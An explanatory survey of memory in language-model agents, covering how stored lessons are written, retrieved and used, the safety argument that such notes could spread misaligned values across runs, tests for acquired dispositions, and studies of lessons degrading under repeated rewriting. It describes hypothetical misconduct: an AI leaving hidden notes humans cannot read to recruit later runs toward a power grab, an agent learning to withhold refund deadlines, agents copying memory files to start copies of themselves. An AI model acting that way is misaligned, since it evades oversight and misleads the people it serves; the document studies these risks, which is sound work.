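# Limits on how far retrieved lessons steer trained language-model agents

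## How a stored lesson reaches a later decision

A language-model agent is a language model that acts on an environment in steps. It reads a web page, a codebase or a description of a simulated house, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. After training, a plain agent carries nothing from one task to the next. If it spends twenty steps finding a setting on a website on Monday, it has to find it again on Tuesday.

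Since 2023, researchers have tried to fix this without changing the model's weights. They store the agent's notes on past tasks outside the model and add some of them to the prompt when a new task arrives. The notes often help, but some writers on AI safety worry that an agent that keeps rereading its own advice could develop dispositions that nobody trained into it. How seriously to take that worry depends on how much a stored note can change a later decision.

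### The memory loop

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that browses websites and repairs software, with a deliberately simple pipeline for reusing lessons from past tasks. To retrieve lessons for a new task, the system converts the task's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of past tasks. By default, it picks the single most similar past task and copies the lessons from that task into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task itself.

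The agent then attempts the task. The record of its observations, its actions and the outcome is called a trajectory. No one grades the attempt, so the same language model rereads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure. In a further call, the model writes up to three lessons, following one set of instructions for successes and another for failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system adds the lessons to the library without removing anything, then takes the next task.

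Other systems differ at almost every point of this loop. Some take their feedback from the environment or from a test suite. Some build the library from a batch of training tasks and then freeze it (the offline setting), where ReasoningBank keeps writing as it works (the online setting). What they share is that the weights stay as they were. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, put the common core into one line. Slightly simplified, it reads:

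y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M is the whole library, and M(x) is the handful of items that retrieval selects for x. The square brackets and semicolon mean that the system joins the two texts into one prompt. The agent's policy, π_θ, is the model with weights θ, viewed as a rule that maps a prompt to behaviour. The output, y, is an answer or an action.

That line covers reading. For writing, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, give a companion:

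M_(i+1) = Cur(M_i, x_i, y_i)

Cur is a curator, which can be the same model with a different prompt. It takes the library at task i, the task itself, and the agent's answer, and returns the library for the next task.

The library M changes from task to task but the weights θ do not, so any difference experience makes between the first task and the thousandth has to pass through M(x), which the model reads as text along with the rest of the prompt. Deleting the library would return the agent to its first-day behaviour. A lesson has no special control over behaviour because it is just a paragraph in the prompt, and its influence depends on weights that were fixed before it was written.

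### Raw experience, lessons and skills

The library can hold quite different things. In an invented example, an agent on a shopping site has to put the cheapest kettle in the basket. It searches for "kettle", sorts by price and opens the top result, at 14 dollars. That kettle is out of stock, so the agent goes back, ticks the box for items in stock, opens the new top result, at 19 dollars, and adds it to the basket.

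The system can store that whole sequence as raw experience and later show it to the agent unchanged. A model can also condense the sequence into a lesson, such as "when looking for the cheapest product, filter out unavailable items before comparing prices". Zhao and colleagues call such a lesson condensed experience. In their definition, raw experience comes from successful trajectories, while lessons can also come from failures.

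A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can load for a kind of task. For the kettle, it might be a routine named `add_cheapest(product_name)` that searches for the product, ticks the stock filter, sorts by price, opens the top result, adds it to the basket, checks the basket and stops. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, say a proper skill has four parts. This routine has a condition for when it applies (the user wants the cheapest available product), a policy (the steps), a condition for stopping (the item is in the basket, or there are no results) and an interface for calling it (the name and the blank for the product). The one-sentence lesson has something like the first two parts but lacks the others.

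Usage in the field is looser than this. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found six senses of the word "skill", including executable code, packaged instruction files and plain natural-language lessons. The border between a lesson and a skill is therefore partly convention, and it helps to check what a system stores before interpreting its terminology.

The kettle trajectory shows which box to tick and what the page looked like when things went wrong. Compressing it into a lesson removes those details, so the lesson could also apply to hotel rooms or train tickets. But the agent then has to recognise a hotel search as the same kind of case and find the right filter on an unfamiliar page. Raw experience spares the agent some of this work, which may be part of why agents rely on it more than on lessons.

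### Six designs

Most of the designs that later experiments build on come from six memory systems. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before trying the same task again, usually with no more than three reflections in memory. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons across tasks. Its agent gathers successes and failures on training tasks, and a model then maintains a list of lessons by adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting entries. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft-playing agent, stores each skill as a program after a second copy of the model has checked that the program completed its task, and fetches the five most relevant skills for each new task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extracts routines from web-browsing trajectories and replaces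 specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single document of strategies and code snippets, which the model revises as it moves from question to question. ReasoningBank shows the agent only lessons, without trajectories, which makes it useful for testing the effect of lessons alone.

Reflexion uses a note when the agent retries the task that produced it, while ExpeL applies its lessons to tasks the agent has never seen, which is much harder. Evidence that reflection helps on a retry is therefore weak evidence that a lesson will steer an agent on a new task.

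### Retrieved lessons and always-loaded files

Many agents also work from instruction files. A coding agent, for instance, may read a project file of house rules at the start of every session. Such a file is text in the prompt, just as a retrieved lesson is, and it is easy to treat the two as one thing. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, keep them apart in their notation:

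a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

The agent draws its action a at step t from a probability distribution that depends on an instruction I, the current observation o_t and the retrieved memory m_t. The instruction is the same at every step of every task, while the retrieved memory varies with the situation.

If the kettle lesson is in an always-loaded file, the agent sees it whenever it books a train, fixes a bug or answers an email. A lesson in a library appears only when the new task resembles the original task closely enough for the lesson to be retrieved. ReasoningBank retrieves one past task per prompt by default, so a library of a thousand past tasks adds roughly as much text to the prompt as a library of ten. Storing more lessons in the library adds candidates for the same small space, and lessons accumulate in the prompt only when they are always loaded.

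The two kinds of text also differ in authority. People often write and review an instruction file, whereas a lesson may enter the library without anyone having read it. Instruction files don't usually make their rules optional, but ReasoningBank's prompt does this for lessons. It tells the agent "You can use it when you feel it's relevant" and instructs it to discuss, at each step, whether to use each item.

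Several of the six systems fall somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues put ExpeL's entire list of lessons into every prompt and retrieve only the trajectories, though they expected that a longer list might need retrieval too. Wang and colleagues run Agent Workflow Memory one website at a time, and in the offline setting the agent sees every workflow for that site. The cumulative version of Dynamic Cheatsheet shows the model the whole sheet. Another version retrieves the three most similar past questions with their answers, but it gives them to the curator, which revises the sheet before the model answers. The answering model still gets the full sheet. A test of ExpeL's lessons therefore measures whether the agent uses lessons that are certain to be in the prompt, and it can't detect a failure to find the right lesson.

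### The chain of conditions

For a lesson to change a later action as it should, four things have to go right. The model must write the lesson correctly (W). Retrieval must place it in the prompt for a task where it applies (R). The agent must use it, in the sense that the lesson shifts what the agent sets out to do (U). And nothing else may override it before the agent acts (N, for "not overridden"). Written as probabilities:

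P(change) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(U | W, R) × P(N | W, R, U)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(R | W) is the chance that retrieval finds the lesson given that the model wrote it correctly. Each later factor likewise counts only the cases in which every earlier step succeeded.

The kettle lesson can fail at any of these points. The model might misidentify what went wrong and write "avoid the cheapest kettle". The lesson might be sound but not be retrieved, because a request for a cheap hotel room matches an earlier hotel task and brings up that task's lessons instead. The agent might have the lesson in its prompt and act as it would have without it. Or it might plan to filter by stock and then drop the plan because this user has said that back-orders are fine. A lesson can also conflict with the model's training, as when it recommends something the model has learned to refuse. Disuse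 and overriding often look alike, since in both cases the agent acts as if the lesson were absent, so telling them apart takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

Here is a worked example with made-up numbers. Suppose that the model writes the lesson correctly with probability 0.8, that retrieval then finds it with probability 0.7, that the agent then uses it with probability 0.5, and that it then survives competition with probability 0.8. The product is

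0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.224, or about 0.22.

Each factor is at least 0.5, but the lesson changes fewer than one in four of the decisions it was meant for because the factors multiply. Moving the lesson into an always-loaded file sets the retrieval factor to 1 and raises the product to 0.32, whereas perfect writing would raise it only to 0.28.

A figure of 0.22 is not negligible, because the model writes the lesson once but the other three conditions apply afresh to every relevant task. Given a correct lesson, the illustrative figures imply a changed action in 28 per cent of relevant decisions, and a busy agent may face thousands of those. Badly written lessons also enter the library, where the agent can retrieve and follow them. They make up a fifth of all lessons in the example, and they may matter most to anyone worried about unwanted behaviour. The last three conditions still limit what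 a bad lesson can do, though their values may differ from those for good lessons.

Published numbers can't replace the invented ones, starting with the first factor, P(W). Ouyang and colleagues checked ReasoningBank's self-judge against the true outcomes on a set of shopping tasks and found it right 72.7 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't give a value for P(W), because a wrong verdict on an attempt is not the same as a wrong lesson from it. When the team simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, the agent's success rate barely changed.

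Success rates are also poor substitutes for the later factors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, ReasoningBank raised success on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent. This 8.3-point gain does not measure the share of decisions that lessons changed, because a lesson can change the steps an agent takes without changing whether it succeeds (average steps per task fell from 9.7 to 8.3), and gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

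How much a stored lesson helps also depends on the model. Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on 100 instances of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o rose from 10 to 99 per cent after it found a short Python program that tries every combination, stored it and kept reusing it. With the same instructions and an empty sheet it reached 19 per cent, so most of the gain came from memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 12 to 14 per cent in the same test, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. It is therefore unclear which figure should go into the product. Claude's score alone also doesn't show whether it failed to store a useful lesson or failed to use one it had stored.

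Li declines to rank systems across papers unless they share a test harness, because the model, tools, prompt space and evaluator often change together. Multiplying rates from different papers makes this problem worse. A retrieval rate measured on lessons that people wrote is not P(R | W) for an agent that writes its own, and a rate of use measured with the lesson guaranteed to be in the prompt may not hold for the lessons that retrieval finds. A sound estimate would need to follow the same lessons through all four links, using one agent, one library and one set of tasks.

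## The claim that stored lessons add up to a disposition

A lesson that meets all four conditions changes one decision. The safety worry is that thousands of such changes could add up. An agent might start with the values its developer tested, collect notes for months and end up with different values without being retrained. So far this argument has been made in essays, with little experimental work behind it.

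Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intended, can shift as it learns on the job. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), argues that memory could carry bad values from a few runs of a model to many. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) draws on both writers and describes three routes by which values could change after release. None of these posts lists its premises, but the arguments share four:

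- Usefulness: developers will give agents memory that lasts across tasks, because it makes them better workers.
- Content: some of what an agent stores will bear on its values as well as its tasks.
- Influence: later runs of the agent will read those notes and act on them.
- Accumulation: the effects will build into something broad and stable, instead of cancelling out or staying local.

### From useful notes to changed values

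The easiest premise to accept is that memory makes an agent more useful. Herd compares an agent without memory to an office worker with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but can't form new memories. The worker could follow written instructions but would never learn which data-entry errors recur. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent with the self-directed long-term memory he had in mind, and he blamed this more on agents' incompetence than on a lack of memory technology. ReasoningBank, which came out later that year, writes lessons without a person choosing them.

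Herd bases the content premise on how beliefs and values interact. Storing the fact that a certain report goes in a certain folder doesn't change an agent's values, but storing the conclusion that AI agents are a kind of person can change how it applies them. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people would then apply those values to a wider group. Herd likens this to a child who finds out where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian. He grants that most learning isn't like this, but he doubts that developers can neatly block the value-shifting beliefs while letting the useful ones in.

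The example works only if the note is in the prompt whenever the question of who counts as a person comes up. A file that is always loaded would guarantee this, but a library searched by similarity would probably leave the note out of most prompts. Herd's argument is therefore stronger for agents with an always-loaded file than for agents that search a library.

Mallen starts from a value that the model already shows occasionally. In his example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually responds in a small, short-sighted way, but once in a while it writes a prominent note urging later runs to care more, in a memory bank that humans can't read. Over time the concern might grow strong enough to motivate a grab for power over the company. Mallen defines memetic spread as a process that "takes an initially rare disposition and makes it more common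 or potent". He also gives a reason to expect dangerous values to spread best, which is that a run that wants long-term influence has a motive to recruit later runs, while a run that merely prefers short variable names does not.

Some made-up numbers show how much this argument needs the influence premise. Suppose that a model without notes acts on an unwanted value in 1 run out of 1,000, and that one of those runs leaves a note recommending it. Retrieval places the note in 2 per cent of later runs, and half of the runs that read it act on it. The new rate is

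0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

about eleven times the old one. In an always-loaded file the note would reach every run, and the rate would be 0.5. But if runs that read the note act on the value no more often than runs that don't, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000 however widely the note travels. Mallen explains why some notes would get written and copied. That later runs would obey them is an assumption.

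In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative, said nobody had seen a clear, concrete example, and left open whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared working documents or further training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), his later post, goes further and presents spread after release as the most plausible near-term way for a model to end up consistently working against its developer. A model that was deceptive from the start would have to get past most of its training and testing, whereas a rare tendency that emerges only in real work might never appear in a test. Even so, Mallen considered this outcome quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. He expected those limits to weaken soon.

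Mallen gives one example of a trait spreading after release. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself on X as "MechaHitler", and he attributes the spread to text on the internet. This is some evidence that a model can pick up a persona from what it reads. It is much weaker evidence about lessons that an agent distils from its own completed tasks, which differ from public posts in content and purpose.

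### Three routes to new values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses accumulation in the most depth. Continual learning is the general term for a system continuing to update after release and retaining those updates.

One route is that developers lose control over how a model extends what it has learned to new cases. During training, a company can remove environments that reward bad behaviour, but after release an agent learns from whatever job it is given, and some jobs reward the wrong things. The post compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

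In a lesson library, this pressure would have to act through the stored lessons. For example, an online shop's customer-service agent might have shorter chats when it doesn't mention the refund deadline. If the model that judges the attempts marks short chats as successes, the library would gain the lesson "don't bring up deadlines the customer hasn't asked about", even though nobody wanted an evasive agent.

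Reflection could also change an agent's goals. The post borrows Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its values as special cases of something simpler and broader, as when a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian. An agent might do the same after noticing that helpfulness and honesty conflict, or after meeting a case in which human preferences give no clear answer. Until recently, a model lost any such conclusion when the chat ended, but a model with memory can write the conclusion down, and other copies can read it.

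Herd calls a similar process value crystallization and thinks it could turn out well or badly. Either way, the agent's conclusion has to be saved in the store. A ReasoningBank lesson about a single shopping task is unlikely to contain a theory of ethics, though a free-form diary would have more room for one.

The remaining route is the one Mallen describes, spread through shared memory. The continual-learning post gives the early example of several copies of the coding agent Claude Code working from one instruction file. It also cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to call them up in other chats and to pass on the prompts that produced them. Those personas relied on users to spread them, which a shared memory would make unnecessary.

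The post's worst case combines the routes. An agent picks up a bad goal that appears only in certain contexts, reflection turns it into a coherent long-term aim, and memory passes it to other copies. Each step is plausible enough to study. But the worst case requires all of them, so their probabilities multiply, as they do for a single lesson, and the post doesn't estimate any of them.

### Whether text in a prompt is strong enough

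Readers of Herd's post disagreed about how much memory can do. The commenter Noosphere89 called learning within the prompt "way too weak to matter" when explaining why models with frozen weights lack certain abilities, and he took this as a reason to expect stronger forms of memory. As a general statement, his description is too sweeping, because GPT-4o's jump on the Game of 24 came mostly from one stored program.

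Another commenter, gwern, discussed the personalisation that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2025. He concluded from users' reports that it was ordinary retrieval plus a written summary of the user. The model recalled a fact from another session either fully or not at all, and it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. He argued that changing the weights would have produced fuzzier recall, with traces of all recent sessions. He had noticed no big benefit from the feature. Raphael Roche, by contrast, felt that as ChatGPT's earlier memory file filled up, the model seemed more intelligent and appeared to share his values.

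These are anecdotes about chatbots, and neither man ran a controlled comparison. Roche's experience is what one would expect from a model that reads a description of its user and adapts to it. The stored text does affect behaviour, but the effect could be as superficial as a change of tone. Gwern's point about all-or-nothing recall is more useful here because it can be tested. If a note works only when retrieval fetches it, its effects should appear when the note is fetched and disappear when it isn't.

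When the commenter plex wrote that most current alignment work would fail with future systems, Herd conceded that aligning the language model remains important because a learning agent is still built around one. A skeptic can add that the same trained weights process every note, so a model trained to refuse a certain request may also refuse when a note recommends complying. The continual-learning post expresses cautious hope on similar grounds, saying it is plausible that reflection will never dramatically override values that training has instilled deeply.

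The same post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks it hopeless to expect a model to build whole new fields of knowledge purely through its context window, the text it can process at once. His argument concerns centuries' worth of unfamiliar ideas. A bad value may take far less text to convey, since "hide mistakes from the user" fits in one line and uses only concepts the model has already learned. His argument therefore doesn't settle how well text can convey values.

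### Four tests for a disposition

Much of this disagreement is vague without a definition of "disposition". In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues start from the psychological notion of a trait, a fairly stable difference between individuals that persists over time and applies across tasks. They use "propensities" for what a system tends to do under various conditions, such as how it refuses or how honest it is, and distinguish these from factual knowledge. An agent that has stored a password can do something new, but it hasn't acquired a trait.

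Persistence and breadth provide two tests, and the dispute about memory requires two more. The shop agent with its lesson about deadlines can be used in all four. Each test compares the agent with the same model using an empty library, since otherwise a tester might attribute a habit to the library when it came from training.

The transfer test gives the agent tasks unlike the one that produced the lesson, such as summarising a contract for a manager. If the agent leaves out awkward clauses there too, it has become generally evasive. If it only skips refund dates in refund chats, it has learned a rule of thumb. However, the agent may summarise the contract candidly only because the search never fetched the lesson. A tester should therefore run the task once with ordinary retrieval, to see how the deployed agent behaves, and once with the lesson placed in the prompt by hand, to see how the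 model would use it.

The removal test deletes the lesson, or the whole library, and repeats the tasks. If the agent is still evasive, the tendency doesn't depend on the stored text.

The next test is whether the habit resists contrary instructions. If the shop adds "tell customers about every deadline" to the task and the habit vanishes at once, it is easy to correct, provided that somebody has noticed it. Failing this test doesn't prove that there was no disposition, since a talkative person can also keep quiet when told to. But in the alarming scenarios, an agent keeps pursuing its aims against its developer's wishes, and a default that one sentence can switch off isn't enough for that.

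The duration test repeats the measurements after several hundred further tasks. The behaviour has to last while newer lessons, some with the opposite advice, compete for space in the prompt. Finding the lesson still in the library doesn't show that the behaviour has lasted, because stored text remains there whether or not the agent still acts on it.

### The model, or the model plus its library

Suppose the shop's agent does badly on three of these tests. It leaves awkward facts out of contract summaries, keeps doing so when told to be complete, and is no better six months later. The shop then deletes the library, and the agent becomes candid again.

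Deleting the files refutes the claim that the model itself had acquired a disposition, but not the claim that the model and its library had acquired one together. The shop's customers always dealt with the combined system, which withheld information from them and would do so again if the shop restored the files.

Pacchiardi and colleagues adopt the wider reading. In their notation a system's output comes from a distribution

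p(· | z, x),

where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which can include its weights and its stored memories. The dot stands for any possible output. Two systems with identical weights and different memories are in different states, so they can have different behavioural profiles. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed in the same direction in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020), before agents of this kind existed. By a meme he meant, roughly, an idea that spreads between minds. He suggested that a system's objective might depend on the memes it currently holds, and he added that it might then have no stable objective at all. The second half of that thought helps the skeptic somewhat. Aims that shift with every batch of retrieved notes would be hard to predict, but they would fail the duration test.

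When the memory is text, writers who worry about it mostly have the wider reading of "disposition" in mind. Herd writes of an agent's "effective" alignment. Mallen considers the objection that current models are stateless because they see only their current input, and replies that manipulating that input might be enough to produce broad bad tendencies. Both concerns apply even if the weights never change.

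The narrower reading still matters for what to do about a bad tendency. If the tendency comes from the files, the shop can find the sentence about deadlines and delete it, which isn't possible if the tendency comes from the weights.

### Where the weights do change

Some of the memory that worries these writers is stored in the model's weights, not in a library. Herd counts fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, as one of three kinds of memory, along with retrieval and context-window management. Mallen includes periodic training on recent conversations and code. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish storage-based learning, which changes an external store but not the weights, from parameter-based learning, which changes the weights.

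Evidence that agents ignore or fail to find their lessons doesn't apply to parameter-based learning. If a company fine-tunes the shop's agent on its hundred shortest chats, the agent doesn't need to find or follow a note to show the new habit. It has the habit even when its library is empty, and the habit may affect tasks that no search would have connected with refunds.

Training can have wide and odd effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on narrow misbehaviour made models misbehave in broader contexts, and a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. They treat these results as signs that similar failures are plausible in storage-based systems. But the results came from changing models' weights, and the paper's other examples come from models that deteriorate within a single long session. None of these examples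 involves a library of stored lessons, so the argument that such a library could cause similar failures rests on analogy.

The continual-learning post makes a related distinction, as a matter of degree. Updates are unbounded if they let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and inscrutable if people can't read them. According to the post, all the risks it discusses are much more severe when updates are both, as changes to the weights usually are. It adds that text could be worse in one respect, because an agent whose learning is stored in ordinary files could copy them to start another agent like itself without having to steal any weights.

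The distinction between stored lessons and a trained disposition is less clear in two cases. A company can train a model on a library of lessons, which puts the lessons partly in the weights. An agent might also store neural activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, instead of text. Its weights would stay fixed, but experiments on written lessons would provide little evidence about how strongly such memories steer it.

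### The skeptical thesis

If a disposition is read narrowly as a property of the model's weights, stored lessons cannot add up to one, almost by definition, because a lesson library does not change the weights. The thesis worth testing is that, in an agent with fixed weights, lessons that the agent distils from ordinary tasks and retrieves as needed will seldom give the agent and its library together a new tendency that transfers to unlike tasks, withstands contrary instructions and lasts as the library grows, or make a rare tendency of that kind common.

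The second sentence is there because of Mallen. Without it, a skeptic could accept Mallen's whole argument and still reply that the bad value was in the model to begin with.

"Ordinary tasks" leaves out text that an attacker has planted in the library. "Distils" leaves out raw experience, which may steer an agent more strongly than lessons do, and "retrieves as needed" leaves out files that the agent reads every time. The thesis is also consistent with lessons helping agents do their work. Some researchers have measured agents refusing fewer harmful requests after retrieving stored experience, so it would be hard to maintain that such experience never weakens trained values, but that claim is not part of the thesis.

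One argument for the thesis is that lessons can lose influence at every step from writing to action, and a broad disposition needs many lessons to retain their influence and encourage the same behaviour. The shop's library might hold both the advice about deadlines and an opposite lesson drawn from an encounter with an angry customer. One argument against the thesis is that the steps need not be independent. An agent that has followed one evasive lesson may produce evasive trajectories and write more evasive lessons from them, so the lessons' influence could grow from round to round.

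The two sides are most likely to misunderstand each other over the word "seldom". Experiments usually report averages, and a small average effect would support the skeptic. But Mallen's argument needs only a few notes that work unusually well and some process that copies them more often than the rest. The average effect of a thousand lessons could be close to zero even if one of them did what he fears. To answer him, a skeptic would have to examine the strongest lessons in a library separately and check whether later runs copy them more often than the others.

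## What goes wrong when experience is written up as lessons

A trajectory can be dozens of steps long and a lesson a few sentences, so the model writing the lesson has to leave out most of the record. In many systems the model also rewrites and merges its older lessons as new trajectories arrive, which researchers call consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and grid puzzles. The lessons tended to help at first and then get worse as the model kept revising them, even when it worked from correct solutions.

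### What the writer leaves out

Some lessons are written without the conditions under which they hold. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, one stored lesson recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance. These help with boiling water but not with freezing it, and the writer left out the condition that the task must require heat.

Other lessons become too vague to use. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite a lesson 50 times, each time showing it the same puzzle, in which the solver must recolour the largest object in a grid. The first version mentioned maximum size, but the fiftieth included an instruction to find the objects with the highest value of an unspecified numeric attribute.

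Sound lessons can also disappear. In one logged update, the library held a usable lesson about joining two grids side by side. The system showed the model two solved puzzles about frames and asked for a full replacement library. The model returned two lessons about frames. The system deleted any old lesson that the reply didn't mention, so the lesson about joining grids was lost although nothing had contradicted it.

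A model can even record a rule that never existed. When GPT-5.4 could see its failed attempts as well as its successes, it mistook a recurring bug in the failed code for an intended operation. Two of the five lessons in the final library gave step-by-step instructions for this imaginary operation.

Zhang's explanation, in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the study, is that the model writes each revision partly from text it generated for the previous one. Surprising details, such as a particular colour or container, are the most likely to drop out, so the library drifts towards what the model would typically write as a good lesson. The explanation fits the examples, but it was proposed after the results were known.

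### GPT-5.4 and the puzzles it had already solved

The best-known result concerns ARC-AGI puzzles. The solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues built a generator for six families of such puzzles, which differ in the objects the rule selects, such as the largest ones, those inside a frame or those of a certain colour. Because they know the family and solution of every puzzle, they can tell when a model merges lessons that don't belong together. At test time they put the whole library of lessons in the prompt, so retrieval can't fail.

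One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with 100 per cent accuracy without memory. The model saw the correct solution to one puzzle at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds through the same puzzles, its accuracy on them was 52.6 per cent. When it saw all the solutions in a single update instead, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, even after 50 rounds.

The paper's main text and chart show that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 54 per cent, so it failed about 46 per cent of the puzzles. The abstract instead gives 54 per cent as the share it failed, and Zhang's web page repeats this.

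The size of the fall may also partly reflect how the puzzles were chosen. The team picked these 19 because GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on them, and scores selected for being perfect tend to drop when the test is repeated. In ten repeats of the experiment, the streamed schedule averaged 55.8 per cent and the single update 70.0 per cent, so the advantage of updating once shrank from about 47 points to 14.

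A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5 per cent of them on an average run without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten. Without memory, it solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs, but with the ten-round library it never solved 13 of them. Bad luck is unlikely to explain these failures, because the team included only puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of its runs without memory. A puzzle with a 50 per cent chance of being solved would go unsolved in all ten runs about one time in a thousand. The lessons seem to have made the model persist with a wrong approach to particular puzzles.

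The pattern also appeared outside the puzzles. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and had declined by the hundredth. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, lessons written by Agent Workflow Memory gave a success rate of 64 per cent when the model had learned from 8 examples, but only 20 per cent when it had learned from 128, no better than with no memory. In ALFWorld, a simulated house, updating in a stream scored 17 to 38 points lower than processing all the trajectories together.

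A good starting library didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons for ALFWorld, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with them. After the much smaller GPT-5-nano had revised the library 200 times, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22, compared to 19 without any memory. Much of the drop may be due to using a weak model for the revisions.

But stronger models also had this problem when they managed their own files. Zhang and colleagues let four of them freely inspect, revise and delete their notes on the puzzle stream. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, so it kept some benefit. The other two, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ended at or below their scores without memory.

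### One faulty lesson at work

What happened to the library in one run on the 19 puzzles shows how a lesson can spoil a task the model could otherwise do. The puzzles covered all six families. After ten passes through them, GPT-5.4's library contained a single lesson, which can be paraphrased as a short procedure:

1. Treat the largest object as a frame.
2. Erase the frame and every object outside it.
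3. Hollow out each object inside it, leaving only the outline.

This procedure is reasonable for some of the puzzles with frames, but the lesson wasn't limited to those puzzles, and no lessons for the other five families remained.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of colour 6 and leave the rest alone. The grid contained a hollow frame of colour 6 and some smaller objects of colour 3. Without memory, the model wrote a short program that deleted everything of colour 6 and solved all 10 test grids. With the lesson in its prompt, it wrote a longer program that treated colour 6 as the colour of the frame, erased the frame, and looked for objects strictly inside it to hollow out. In the paper's illustrated example, there were none, so the program returned an empty grid. It got all 10 test grids wrong.

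In another run, the library contained advice to keep the objects with the most common shape, but the new puzzle required keeping the largest object. The programs that GPT-5.4 wrote with and without memory did the same thing to the objects they selected, but the one written with memory selected them using the library's rule. GPT-5.4 scored 10 out of 10 without memory and 2 out of 10 with it.

### Which part of the updating does the damage

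Information can be lost when a model first condenses a solution into a lesson, when old lessons bias how it writes new ones, or when it rewords old lessons. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, and varied only what the model could see or edit.

| How the model updates its library | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
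| Rewrites existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons and sees the old ones, but can't change them | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but can't reword them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step, but in its table, forbidding rewriting recovers about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well recovers another 20. The ranking of these steps is uncertain because the default score varied by almost 7 points between runs, the paper doesn't report this variation for the three restricted versions, and hiding the old lessons stopped helping when the model was given eight puzzles per update.

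ReasoningBank only adds lessons, so it avoids the damage from rewriting them. Any loss occurs when it first condenses a trajectory, and the puzzle results suggest that this loss can be modest. Lessons written without access to earlier lessons scored 70.0 per cent, about the same as the 70.4 per cent for solutions stored in ordinary prose. Only solutions stored as code did clearly better, which is consistent with GPT-4o's success with a saved program on the Game of 24.

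### Keeping the episodes instead

If consolidation destroys information, an agent that stores its experience without merging it should do at least as well as one that merges it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers compared three policies on the puzzle stream. One forced the model to consolidate at every step. Another let it choose whether to keep a solved puzzle, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The third allowed only keeping and deleting, so the library held only selected raw episodes. This episode-only policy matched or beat the policy with free choice. When the researchers showed the solver only the lessons from the free-choice library, accuracy was no better than without memory.

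The ten-run repeats don't support the abstract's general claim that agents with free choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. Free choice was ahead by about 6 points with one puzzle per update, but behind by 8 with eight puzzles and by about 4 with thirty-two. The evidence for raw episodes is much stronger, because they raised accuracy from 38.6 per cent with no memory to 76.6 per cent, with no decline over the stream.

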